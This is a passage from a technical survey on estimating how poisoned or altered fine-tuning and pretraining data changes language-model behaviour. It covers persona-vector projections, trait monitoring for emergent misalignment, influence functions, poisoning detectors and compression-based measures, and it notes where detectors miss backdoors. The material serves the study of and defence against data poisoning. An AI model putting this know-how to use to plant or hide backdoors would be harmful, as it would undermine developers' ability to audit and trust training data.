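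Kowal and colleagues tested how well the scores rank examples within a dataset. They took four datasets, each with half its examples misaligned, removed the highest-scoring examples, and fine-tuned a model again. The trait became much weaker each time. The projection methods did better than ordinary influence functions for bad medical advice and misaligned opinions. For wrong mathematics, the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions, and the cruder version sometimes failed completely. They attribute this to the distance between the training subject and the test questions. Emergent misalignment is also hardest to foresee when the two are far apart.

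A dataset can have a low average projection difference and still contain a few strongly harmful examples, so the average alone can be misleading. In one experiment, training on the whole insecure-code dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, but training on a small, high-scoring part of it gave a score around ten times higher.

On OASST1, a set of conversations written by people, the cruder version worked best. Keeping only the safest 5% of the data gave the same instruction-following score as the full dataset and lowered the "evil" score from 2.3 to 0.8. *DataShield* (2026) applied a similar method to harmless instruction data, using a vector for compliance with requests. To avoid generating the model's own responses, it used the activation at the last token of the prompt instead. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples sharply raised the success rate of attacks on two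 chat models, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples left their safety intact.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, did not use the training data. They recorded the activations of test questions in 32-billion-parameter models before fine-tuning, measured how far each one extended along 150 random directions, and used these measurements to predict how aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Like Nadaf's forecast, this method identifies which questions are vulnerable, but not which dataset causes the misalignment. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the original model determined everything, different datasets would produce almost the same scores on every question, but the scores differ.

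Measuring activations after a little training gives a clearer signal. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used activation directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded how far its average activation had moved along each direction. They fitted a predictor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models of seven to nine billion parameters. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came no later than the misaligned behaviour.

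The total distance moved would not have been enough to separate two Llama models that had moved about equally far along the main direction of change but gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time. The predictor needed all seven values to tell them apart. It also needed 48 earlier training runs with known results, and Nghiem and colleagues expect that a new architecture or training method may require refitting it. Comparing an altered dataset with its clean counterpart this way would take two short training runs, which is feasible for fine-tuning but much harder for pretraining.

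### Knowing which trait to look for

A persona vector measures only its own trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight trait directions to compare two kinds of training text, both designed to implant the same seven facts in a model. Only the sycophancy direction separated the two kinds for every fact. The paper notes that its detector can't flag a dataset whose problem nobody anticipated, which is the case that matters most in practical data screening.

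Measuring a long list of traits helps, but knowing which traits to include is hard. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to show more of each of 24 traits and measured the change in the other 23. Across all their methods, the typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended change. An analyst would probably not think to check for some of these side effects. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, and fine-tuning for duty-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57.

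The best predictor of these side effects was the same fine-tuning experiment on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Instructing the model to show the trait, and observing what else changed, gave a correlation of 0.58 without any training. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a strong language model from Anthropic, reached about 0.35 at best. An analyst could therefore use instructions to choose further traits to measure, but would still miss many.

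### Different models, different vectors

Each persona vector belongs to one model at one point in its training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for four traits from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3, but they could still steer the finished chat model. A vector from an old checkpoint may therefore still point in roughly the right direction, even though its scores aren't comparable with those from a newer one. Because usable vectors appear so early, someone could in principle train a model on a small part of a pretraining dataset and use it to screen the rest.

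The vector for a trait can also change within a single model. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that a model encodes the same trait differently when it plays a different character, and that detectors built from the default assistant may get worse as the model moves away from that role. This could matter for backdoors, because a trigger may switch the model into a character for which nobody extracted a vector.

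### Good data in the wrong context

Some datasets cause harm even though they contain no bad examples of any trait. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting. For example, one dataset recommended sharing or keeping research data, and another recommended selecting farm animals by sex. They then asked the models about similar situations in which the same advice would be wrong, such as how to handle an app's user data or how to treat people at work.

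| Test subject | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |

The ranges cover the four models. A judge model had already removed the few training examples it classified as misaligned, so filtering individual examples could not have prevented this. Results on general alignment tests hardly changed either. On the usual emergent-misalignment questions, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2.0% of the time.

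Bakman and colleagues trace the effect to the prompts. Before fine-tuning, the models already represented the test questions much like the training questions, so training shifted both in a similar way. A projection difference computed on the training prompts doesn't include the test questions. An analyst could compare the representations of the two sets of questions in advance, but would first have to guess that research data and app data might get mixed up.

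These measures also don't capture how examples interact. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably reduce the harm from the research-data advice, but adding good answers from the test subject could eliminate it. What the original examples taught therefore depended on the rest of the dataset. The change in the mean gradient and the average projection difference both score each example independently and then average the scores. Like the divergences, they therefore fail on the number lists of Clarke and colleagues, where clean data made the backdoor appear.

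## Influence functions

An influence function uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how far altered examples move a model's parameters, which the change in the mean gradient doesn't show. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to work out how much a single observation affects an estimate. For an altered dataset, influence functions predict how much a behaviour will change, in the units used to measure it, without training on the altered data.

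### Deriving the estimate

Suppose the parameters θ₀ minimise the average loss on the clean data, L_P(θ). Altering a fraction ε of the data turns this loss into

L_ε(θ) = (1 − ε)L_P(θ) + εL_Q(θ)

where L_Q is the average loss on the altered examples. Training on the altered dataset leads to the minimum of L_ε. Its approximate position follows in four steps.

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇L_P(θ₀) = 0.
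2. At the same point, the gradient of the new loss is εg, where g = ∇L_Q(θ₀) − ∇L_P(θ₀) is the altered-minus-clean gradient. The product εg is the change in the mean gradient, Δ.
3. Moving the parameters by a small step δ changes this gradient by about Hδ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, which describes how quickly the slope changes in each direction.
4. The gradient is zero again at the new minimum, so εg + Hδ = 0, which gives

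δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

Multiplying this movement by the gradient of a behaviour, ∇b, gives the predicted behaviour change:

change in b ≈ −ε ∇b · H⁻¹g

The forecast from a single training step was −η ∇b · Δ. The influence estimate replaces the step size η, which is the same in every direction, with the matrix H⁻¹. Parameters therefore move further in directions where the loss is flat than in directions where it curves sharply. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that the error in δ is of order ε² if the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction at θ₀.

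### The estimate in the toy regression

Halving the squared errors and dividing the whole loss by the 1,000 rows doesn't move the minimum, and it lets us keep using the gradients from the previous section. The ridge penalty then has strength 0.01. Since every clean row has x = (1, 0), H has 1.01 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second weight's curvature of 0.01 comes entirely from the penalty.

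| Edit | Estimated weights | Estimated change on (1, 1) | True change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.0099, 1) | 1.01 | 0.502 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.0099, 0) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The estimate is exactly right for edits B and C. It is also much larger for edit A, the backdoor, than for C, which was not true of any distance between the datasets or their gradients. But for A it is twice as large as it should be.

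The reason is that edit A changes the curvature, while the derivation used the clean curvature throughout. The ten rows altered by A have x₂ = 1, so they constrain the second weight and double the curvature in that direction from 0.01 to 0.02. If we recalculate H with these rows included, the same formula gives the exact solution, with weights of 0.0050 and 0.4975. This correction is a Newton step. Edit C needs no such correction because it doesn't change the inputs, and only the inputs determine the curvature in a linear regression.

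The error grows quickly with the number of altered rows:

| Rows changed as in edit A | Estimated prediction on (1, 1) | True prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.502 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 0.910 |

The last estimate is absurd because no target in the data is above 1. A small ε therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy. The altered examples must also add little curvature compared with the clean data and the penalty. A rare trigger is the worst case because the clean data provide almost no curvature for it. The uncorrected estimate also doesn't capture how clean data can strengthen a backdoor. On the input (0, 1), which has the trigger without the task, the estimate is 1 with or without the 990 clean rows, but the true prediction rises from 0.333 to 0.498 when they are included.

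### Damping

A neural network's Hessian often has no inverse, because the loss is completely flat in some directions, and it may even curve downwards in others. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, describe the usual solution. They replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, an approximation that never curves downwards, and add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction:

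H_λ = G + λI

Damping divides the gradient in a direction with curvature h by h + λ instead of h, so the estimate can't become infinite.

The 0.01 in the toy regression is a form of damping, and it is the right size because training used a penalty of that strength. In a large network, the analyst usually has to choose λ, and the choice matters most for rare triggers. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 would reduce the estimate for edit A from 10.0 to 0.11, and the estimate for edit C only from 0.0100 to 0.0091. A would still rank above C at both values, but the size of the predicted backdoor would depend almost entirely on λ.

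H_λ is also too large to store. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 17 million weights, so its curvature matrix has about 280 trillion entries. A common approximation, K-FAC, ignores the curvature between layers and builds each layer's matrix from two smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For this layer, these two matrices have 34 million entries in total. A refinement, EK-FAC, corrects the amount of curvature along each direction that K-FAC identifies.

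### Networks that aren't at a minimum

The derivation started from a minimum, but developers usually stop training a network before it reaches one. Its parameters would keep moving if training continued, even on unaltered data. The formula still gives a number, which approximates a quantity called the proximal Bregman response. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, write it as the parameters θ that minimise

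(1/N) Σ D(zᵢ; θ, θ̂) + ε ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

Here θ̂ is the network's current parameters, z is the example that gets extra weight, and the sum runs over the N training examples. D is a Bregman divergence, which grows as the model's predictions on a training example move away from its current ones. The first term penalizes changes to the predictions, the second favors parameters that fit z, and the third penalizes changes to the parameters. Without z, the best choice is θ̂ itself, so the result does not include the effects of unfinished training.

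Influence functions measure something narrower than behaviour change. They estimate how the existing model would adjust to an example while keeping its other predictions nearly fixed, whereas behaviour change compares two complete training runs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore interprets influence as a trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining. Only experiments can show whether influence also predicts the result of retraining.

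### How damage grows with the altered fraction

The derivation also predicts how much an alteration harms ordinary performance. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small step δ raises it by about ½δᵀHδ. Since δ is proportional to ε, the rise is proportional to ε². In the toy regression, the average squared error on the clean rows is 0.000098 when edit C is applied to ten rows and 0.000392, four times as much, when it is applied to twenty.

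Halder and colleagues found a different pattern in pretraining. They corrupted a controlled share of the training tokens and compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matched model trained on clean data. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law, Cε^a, with a non-integer exponent a that drifted during training and was higher for larger models at comparable points in training.

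This conflicts with the smooth theory. Halder and colleagues prove that if the loss depends smoothly enough on ε around a well-defined minimum, the rise can contain only whole powers of ε, usually starting with ε². Stopping training before the minimum brings back a term in ε, but they argue that this can't explain the exponents of their stronger models. Over a limited range of ε, though, the sum of a linear and a quadratic term looks much like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2, so the fitted exponents alone are weaker evidence against the smooth theory than they may appear.

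Their own explanation combines heavy-tailed data, in which rare extreme examples carry much of the information, with a learner that limits the effect of anything beyond a cutoff τ. Raising the cutoff loses less of the clean information, so that error falls as τ^(−β). But it also gives the poison more effect, which grows as ετ^γ. The two balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the loss then rises as

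ε^(2β/(β+γ))

If β and γ are equal, the exponent is 1, so halving the amount of poison only halves the damage. Under the smooth theory, the damage would fall to a quarter.

Nobody sets such a cutoff when training a language model. Halder and colleagues suggest that training time has the same effect, because a model learns quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones. A run of a given length leaves the flattest directions mostly unlearned. A little poison can move the parameters furthest in these directions, like the second weight in edit A, and longer training reaches more of them.

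The theorem about smooth losses holds, and simulations confirm the fractional exponents in a simplified regression that Halder and colleagues can solve exactly. The exponent in this regression also depends on the amount of data. In one version of it, the exponent is 1 when data is plentiful and 0.5 when the number of samples grows only as fast as the number of parameters. With so few samples, a single poisoned sample can dominate its parameter, and ε determines only how many parameters this happens to.

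The link to language models is still a hypothesis. It requires the flat directions to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, and the evidence for this comes from one model with 168 million parameters. It also requires the training time to be close to a crossover point that moves as ε changes. The experiments compared different values of ε at the same training time, so this condition can hold only roughly.

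### Removing groups of examples

Most research on influence functions starts with a model trained on a set of examples and tries to predict how the model would change without some of them. Someone who has only the altered model is in the same position. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested such predictions on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the task hard by grouping examples that would affect the model in similar ways, such as those with similar features or gradients. Then they retrained the model without each group.

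The estimates ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. But the absolute errors were often large, and in most settings the estimates were too small. Newton steps were far more accurate, but they require a new matrix inverse for every group.

The toy regression has the same problem when we start from the model trained on edit A. Using the curvature at that model, the influence function estimates that removing the ten altered rows lowers the prediction on (1, 1) by 0.25, but the true fall is 0.50. The estimate is therefore half the true value, whereas it was twice the true value when we started from the clean model. Removing one altered row changes little because the other nine still have the same effect on the fit, and the estimate adds up ten of these small changes.

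Koh and colleagues showed that the good ranking depends on properties of real datasets, and they constructed counterexamples where it fails. They also found that in a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, a worker's estimated influence was unrelated to the number of examples that worker had contributed, which is another reason not to rely on counts.

### Differentiating through the training run

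Influence estimates were much less successful for neural networks until researchers stopped relying on an approximate Hessian. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates how the final model depends on the weight of each training example by differentiating through the entire training run. Each training step computes new parameters from the current parameters and a batch of examples, so MAGIC can work backwards from the final measurement, adding up how much the weights of each step's examples contributed. The calculation doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

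To test it, they used the linear datamodeling score:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share of examples.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record an output, such as the loss on one test example.
3. Predict the same outputs with the influence method, without retraining.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs.

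A perfect ranking scores 1. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. On instruction tuning of Google's Gemma-2B, it scored 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close in absolute terms, whereas those of the existing methods weren't of the right order of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed larger fractions of the data, up to 20%.

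The random seed and data order must stay fixed for these scores, so they predict the result of one particular run. Predicting the average result over different seeds requires repeating the calculation for several of them. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight changes the result predictably. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. A few hundred ordinary training steps at the start can be enough to fix this, but the method then can't account for the data used in those steps.

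A more basic limitation is that the datamodeling score uses random subsets, whereas poisoned examples all push the model the same way. MAGIC removes the error in calculating the derivative, but it still extrapolates linearly from that derivative. In the toy regression, the influence estimate of 0.25 for removing edit A's rows uses the exact derivative but is only half the true value. A high score therefore doesn't show that a method would predict the size of a backdoor.

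### Cost

Calculating influences on one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model. For the image classifier, this took about 15 minutes on a single processor, which was faster than the older methods. But MAGIC needs a new calculation for each output, while the older methods can reuse most of their computation across outputs.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this computation. Because differentiation is linear, one backward calculation, or replay, can measure a weighted combination of many outputs. They run a limited number of replays on carefully chosen combinations and reconstruct each output's influences from the results. The table gives their average datamodeling scores for 500 outputs after removing 1% of the data. The language model has 92 million parameters, and its scores cover only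 fine-tuning.

| Method | Replays | Image classifier | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Chosen combinations | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Chosen combinations | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Full MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

A fifth of the replays thus gives about half the score. This shortcut is useful for someone who needs separate influences for many outputs, but it may not be necessary for predicting how an alteration changes one behaviour. The average of a differentiable behaviour over 500 prompts is a weighted combination of outputs, so a single replay gives its exact derivative.

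An analyst who wants to ask many questions about the same dataset should calculate the training gradients once and store them, but full gradients take up too much space. Heo and colleagues compress them by first rescaling each gradient by the curvature, then keeping only the directions in which the training gradients vary most. They store the sign of the value in each direction as a single bit, and one shared scale for each part of the network.

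They tested this on GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, by retraining it. With 96 kilobytes per example, their method had a higher datamodeling score than every compression method they compared it with had at 1,536 kilobytes. At 384 kilobytes, its score was close to that of K-FAC with uncompressed gradients, which take 162 megabytes. Retraining models with between one and 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so for these they checked only whether the compressed gradients gave similar rankings to EK-FAC. On GPT-2, closer agreement with EK-FAC usually went with a higher datamodeling score, so the comparison is reasonable, but it can't reveal errors that EK-FAC itself makes on the larger models.

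### Do the influential examples carry the property?

An example can have high influence on an output without being obviously related to it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by choosing a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and removing every training sentence they could identify as containing it. They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. For the test questions that only the model trained on the full data got right, they checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences.

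The models used GPT-2 architectures and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each question, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on the correct answer minus their influence on an incorrect one. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the property under the best of three influence methods.

| Property | Share of the top ten |
| --- | --- |
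| "There are" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" | up to 86% |
| Question word order, or words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, general text | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

K-FAC worked best for grammar. The method without curvature correction was consistently the weakest, which supports using more than the gradient. But a standard keyword search found the reflexive sentences perfectly and matched the best influence method on question word order.

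Facts were harder both to trace and to test. Removing the sentences that supported them lowered the models' accuracy by less than four percentage points, so the models must have got many answers right in other ways. Among the ten most influential Wikipedia sentences, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb made up 22% of these sentences, and most of these fragments named at least one of the two things. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high rank to their rescaling of all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short sentence. All these results come from one random seed.

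A sentence without the property isn't necessarily a mistake, though. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn how to use "himself". Dai and colleagues tested such indirect evidence by retraining language models with about 67 million parameters. For each of fifteen grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it and removed the 60,000 most influential of the others, about 2.5% of the data. For every phenomenon in all five sets of models, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of the same length and similar vocabulary. The median difference was about 12 percentage points.

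For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples did less harm than removing the indirect ones. The effect was also fairly specific, since removing a phenomenon's own indirect examples caused a median drop of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another phenomenon's.

Influence functions can therefore find examples that affected the model even when their content looks irrelevant. An investigator needs this ability for alterations like the hidden slants in *Phantom Transfer*. But an influential example may be clean, so the investigator still has to find out which of the highly ranked examples somebody altered.

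### Finding altered examples

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single test image on which a classifier misbehaves. Ranking the training images by their influence on this image doesn't work well. With EK-FAC, no more than 3.2% of the flagged images were poisoned in any of six tests on two collections of small photographs. Li and colleagues therefore measure how each training image's influence changes when they give the test image a random label and blur, rotate or recolour it. This breaks the link with the poisoned images, so their influence falls consistently, while the influence of clean images changes in no clear pattern. The method flags a training image if its influence falls sharply under nearly all the transformations.

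After the model was retrained without the flagged images, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six tests. The next-best methods achieved this in three. But between 63% and 98% of the flagged images were clean. In one test, the method had to flag about 3,800 images to catch 500 poisoned ones. Discarding so many clean images may be acceptable when clean data is plentiful, but the number of flagged images cannot be used to estimate how many were poisoned.

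One of the attacks made invisible changes to correctly labelled images. On the smaller of the two classification tasks, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but removing the flagged images eliminated the attack. Removing only the other 80.6% left the attack success rate at 100%. Nearly all of the behaviour change came from about a fifth of the altered examples, so even an exact count of the poisoned images would have overstated the alteration's effective size about fivefold. The method also depends on having an observed example of the misbehaviour. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of an affected test image, removing the flagged images left the same attack fully intact.

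Another approach leaves out ∇b and uses the length of the estimated parameter change, ‖εH⁻¹g‖, so it doesn't require a known behaviour. In the toy regression, this length is 1.00 for edit A, zero for B and 0.0099 for C, so it ranks all three correctly without any test on the trigger. But it can't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, and damping affects it as strongly as it affects the full estimate.

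Quinzan and colleagues use a similar length to compare a suspicious batch of coding prompts with a benign reference batch. They sample a model's responses to each prompt, estimate how far training on each response would move the parameters, and test whether the average is higher for the suspicious batch. They reason that insecure code fits poorly with what the model has learned, so training on it would require a larger change. They don't need the original training data because they estimate the curvature from 100 samples of similar code.

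They measured detection by the probability that a contaminated batch scores higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. On prompts about logins and access rights, this probability was between roughly 0.6 and 0.85 at the lowest contamination tested, and close to 1 once 40% to 50% of the batch was malicious. On prompts about cloud systems and networks, it peaked between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the model. The false alarm rate was close to the level they had set. The batches contained prompts for a finished model, not training data, and the three models tested had at most seven billion parameters.

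*Infusion* (2026), which Quinzan and colleagues cite, showed that small influence-guided edits to training data can also be used to shift a model's behaviour.

Applying the batch test to a training set would be harder, because averaging dilutes the effect of rare examples. Suppose each altered example scores one standard deviation above the clean average. If 1% of the examples are altered, the average rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation, and the dataset and the reference would each need about 180,000 examples for the difference to reach three standard errors. At 0.01%, they would each need 1.8 billion, and the test would have to compute a gradient for every example. Adding examples also wouldn't remove the effect of ordinary differences between the dataset and the reference.

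## Compression and description length

A compression-based measure defines the size of a change as the number of bits needed to describe the altered dataset to somebody who already has the clean one. Influence estimates need a model, a choice of damping and usually a behaviour to look for, but this measure can do without all three.

In the toy regression, the recipient has 1,000 identical rows and needs to know which ten changed and what they changed to. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten rows out of 1,000, so identifying them takes about 78 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number. If every entry is 0 or 1, three more bits describe the new row, which is the same for all ten. Edits A, B and C therefore each take 81 bits to describe, though only A creates a backdoor. A code that listed only the changed entries would describe B and C in slightly fewer bits.

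Naming ten rows out of 2,000 takes 88 bits. Each doubling of the dataset adds about one bit per altered row but halves the altered fraction. Going from OATML's smallest standard dataset to its largest adds between four and five bits to locate each of the 250 documents, or about 1,100 bits in all, which is very little next to 420,000 tokens of planted text. Both the description length and the effect hardly changed, so description length fits the results for simple backdoors better than the altered fraction does. However, it fits edit C poorly, because that edit's effect halves when the dataset doubles.

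The 78 bits also record the positions of the altered rows, even though row order does not affect the regression weights.

### The shortest possible description

Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(x|y), is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns y into x. If x is the altered dataset and y is the clean one, K(x|y) is the size of the change under the best possible encoding. Switching to another programming language changes K(x|y) by at most a constant.

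The length of the shortest program that converts one dataset into the other depends on the direction. A program that deletes ten documents from the clean dataset only has to identify them, but a program that restores them has to contain their text. Information distance is the larger of the two lengths, max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}.

Nobody can compute K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever stop. A search can keep finding shorter programs, so practical methods give upper bounds on K, but useful lower bounds are nearly impossible. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that any formal system has a limit above which it can't prove the complexity of any particular string, and that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits.

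The upper bounds can also be far too high. For example, a pseudorandom number generator can expand a short seed into gigabytes of noise. An ordinary compressor can't shrink this noise, even though a short program can reproduce it exactly.

### Ordinary compressors and file differences

Normalised compression distance replaces K with the output length of a real compressor, such as gzip:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

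C is the compressed length, and xy is the first file followed by the second. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) gives an example with short strings. Two similar strings compress to 4 bytes each and to 5 bytes together, so their distance is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. An unrelated string compresses to 5 bytes alone and to 8 bytes together with the first, so its distance from the first is (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80.

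The division makes the result hard to interpret for small edits. In the toy regression, an ideal compressor would need about 13 bits for the clean dataset, ten for the number of rows and three for the row that repeats. It would need about 94 bits for the altered dataset, and about the same for the two datasets together. The distance is (94 − 13)/94 = 0.86, close to the maximum, although 99% of the rows are the same. In a dataset of varied text, an edit of 81 bits would give a distance of almost zero.

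Ordinary compressors also miss repeated strings that are far apart. Gzip usually searches only the last 32 kilobytes, so when it compresses two copies of a large file in a row, the first copy doesn't help it compress the second. The distance between the file and itself is then near 1. Researchers comparing malware have worked around this by interleaving chunks of the two files.

Compression distances work well for sorting whole files into types, especially malware, when there are few labelled examples. Even then, accuracy depends heavily on the details of the method. Hurwitz and colleagues started from a standard setup with gzip and raised accuracy on handwritten digits by 0.62 just by changing details such as the compressor and the way of combining two images.

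A file difference is more practical for large datasets. Programs such as diff list the lines to insert, delete or replace to turn y into x, and the compressed length of this list is an upper bound on K(x|y), apart from a small constant. If the order of the examples doesn't matter, matching them by hash first avoids counting every moved example as a change. But this length, like the edit distance, is very large if someone harmlessly rewords every answer.

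### Code length under a language model

A language model can also act as a compressor. Entropy coding stores a token in about −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p, so the model's total loss on a document, converted to bits, is the document's compressed length. The best program that uses a neural network compresses one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 97 megabytes, including the program itself, while gzip compresses it to about 323 megabytes.

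To estimate K(x|y) this way, an analyst can train a model on the clean dataset and add up the code lengths of the altered examples. The expected extra code length from coding altered examples with a model of the clean data is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Anyone who can train the model can also run this calculation, since computing the loss on a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it.

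Using a language model as the compressor in normalised compression distance works less well. *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff, 2024) found that better compression didn't reliably improve classification. The likely reason is that two unrelated texts joined together look unlike anything in the model's training data.

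The main problem with using code length to measure poisoning is that it measures how unpredictable the data is. A page of random characters has a very long code, but a model learns little from it. A fluent answer with a hidden slant may have a short code.

### Separating structure from noise

The minimum description length principle splits a description into two parts:

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe a model H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to encode the data D using that model. The best model minimizes the sum of the two. A pattern that recurs throughout the data is worth including in the model, which describes it only once, while random detail is encoded as part of L(D|H).

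Storing every parameter of a neural network would make L(H) absurdly large. Prequential coding avoids this by encoding the training process:

1. Start with an untrained model that the sender and the recipient both have.
2. Encode the next training item using the model's current probabilities.
3. Train the model on that item, then repeat. The recipient can decode the item and make the same update.

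The total cost is the sum of the losses along the way. To estimate how much of it describes the model, one subtracts the cost of encoding the same items with the finished model:

structure ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_final(zᵢ)]

Here Pᵢ is the model just before it trains on item zᵢ. The quantity is the area between the loss curve during training and the curve's final level. This area is zero for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and small for trivial data, because the loss falls at once.

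Suppose the toy regression predicts each target from the rows before it and codes its errors under a normal distribution with variance 1, so that an error of e adds 0.72e² bits to the code length. The table gives the structure learned when the ten altered rows come last and when they come first.

| Edit | Bits to describe the edit | Bits learned, altered rows last | Bits learned, altered rows first | Prediction on (1, 1) |
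| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 81 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.502 |
| B | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 81 | 0.008 | 0.37 | 0.0099 |

The bits learned rank the edits correctly in both orders, although C's value depends heavily on the order. They also behave correctly when clean data is added. With another 1,000 clean rows at the start and the altered rows last, A stays at 2.1 bits and C falls by half. This calculation measures only how well the regression predicts the targets. A language model in pretraining predicts every token, so it would also learn something from the changed inputs in edit B.

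### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues turned this separation into a formal measure. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a computing budget T, and choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and X is the whole dataset. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, the structure that a learner with this budget can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that learner. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly maximal entropy, which matches what a real model could learn from it.

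Epiplexity can be estimated with prequential coding or with requential coding, which is more rigorous but usually takes two to ten times as long. Requential coding trains a student model on text sampled from a teacher model and adds up the divergence between the two models at every step. Prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones, but the two methods tend to rank similar datasets in the same order.

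In one experiment, language models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after a simple fixed rule had updated it 48 times. One rule produced data with little structure or randomness, another produced almost pure randomness, and a third produced both randomness and a lot of structure. The three programs that generated the data were nearly the same length, so a description of the change from one to another would have been very short.

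Another experiment used the same chess games in two formats. Predicting the final board and then the moves was harder than predicting the moves and then the board, and it produced higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the harder format was better at judging who was ahead and about equally good at chess puzzles. Among natural datasets, web text had the most epiplexity and small images had the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was random. Finzi and colleagues also reanalysed a method for selecting pretraining data and found that it had chosen data with higher epiplexity, which is consistent with the method's better results on later tasks. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) has since used epiplexity to choose data directly.

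### Would learned structure predict behaviour change?

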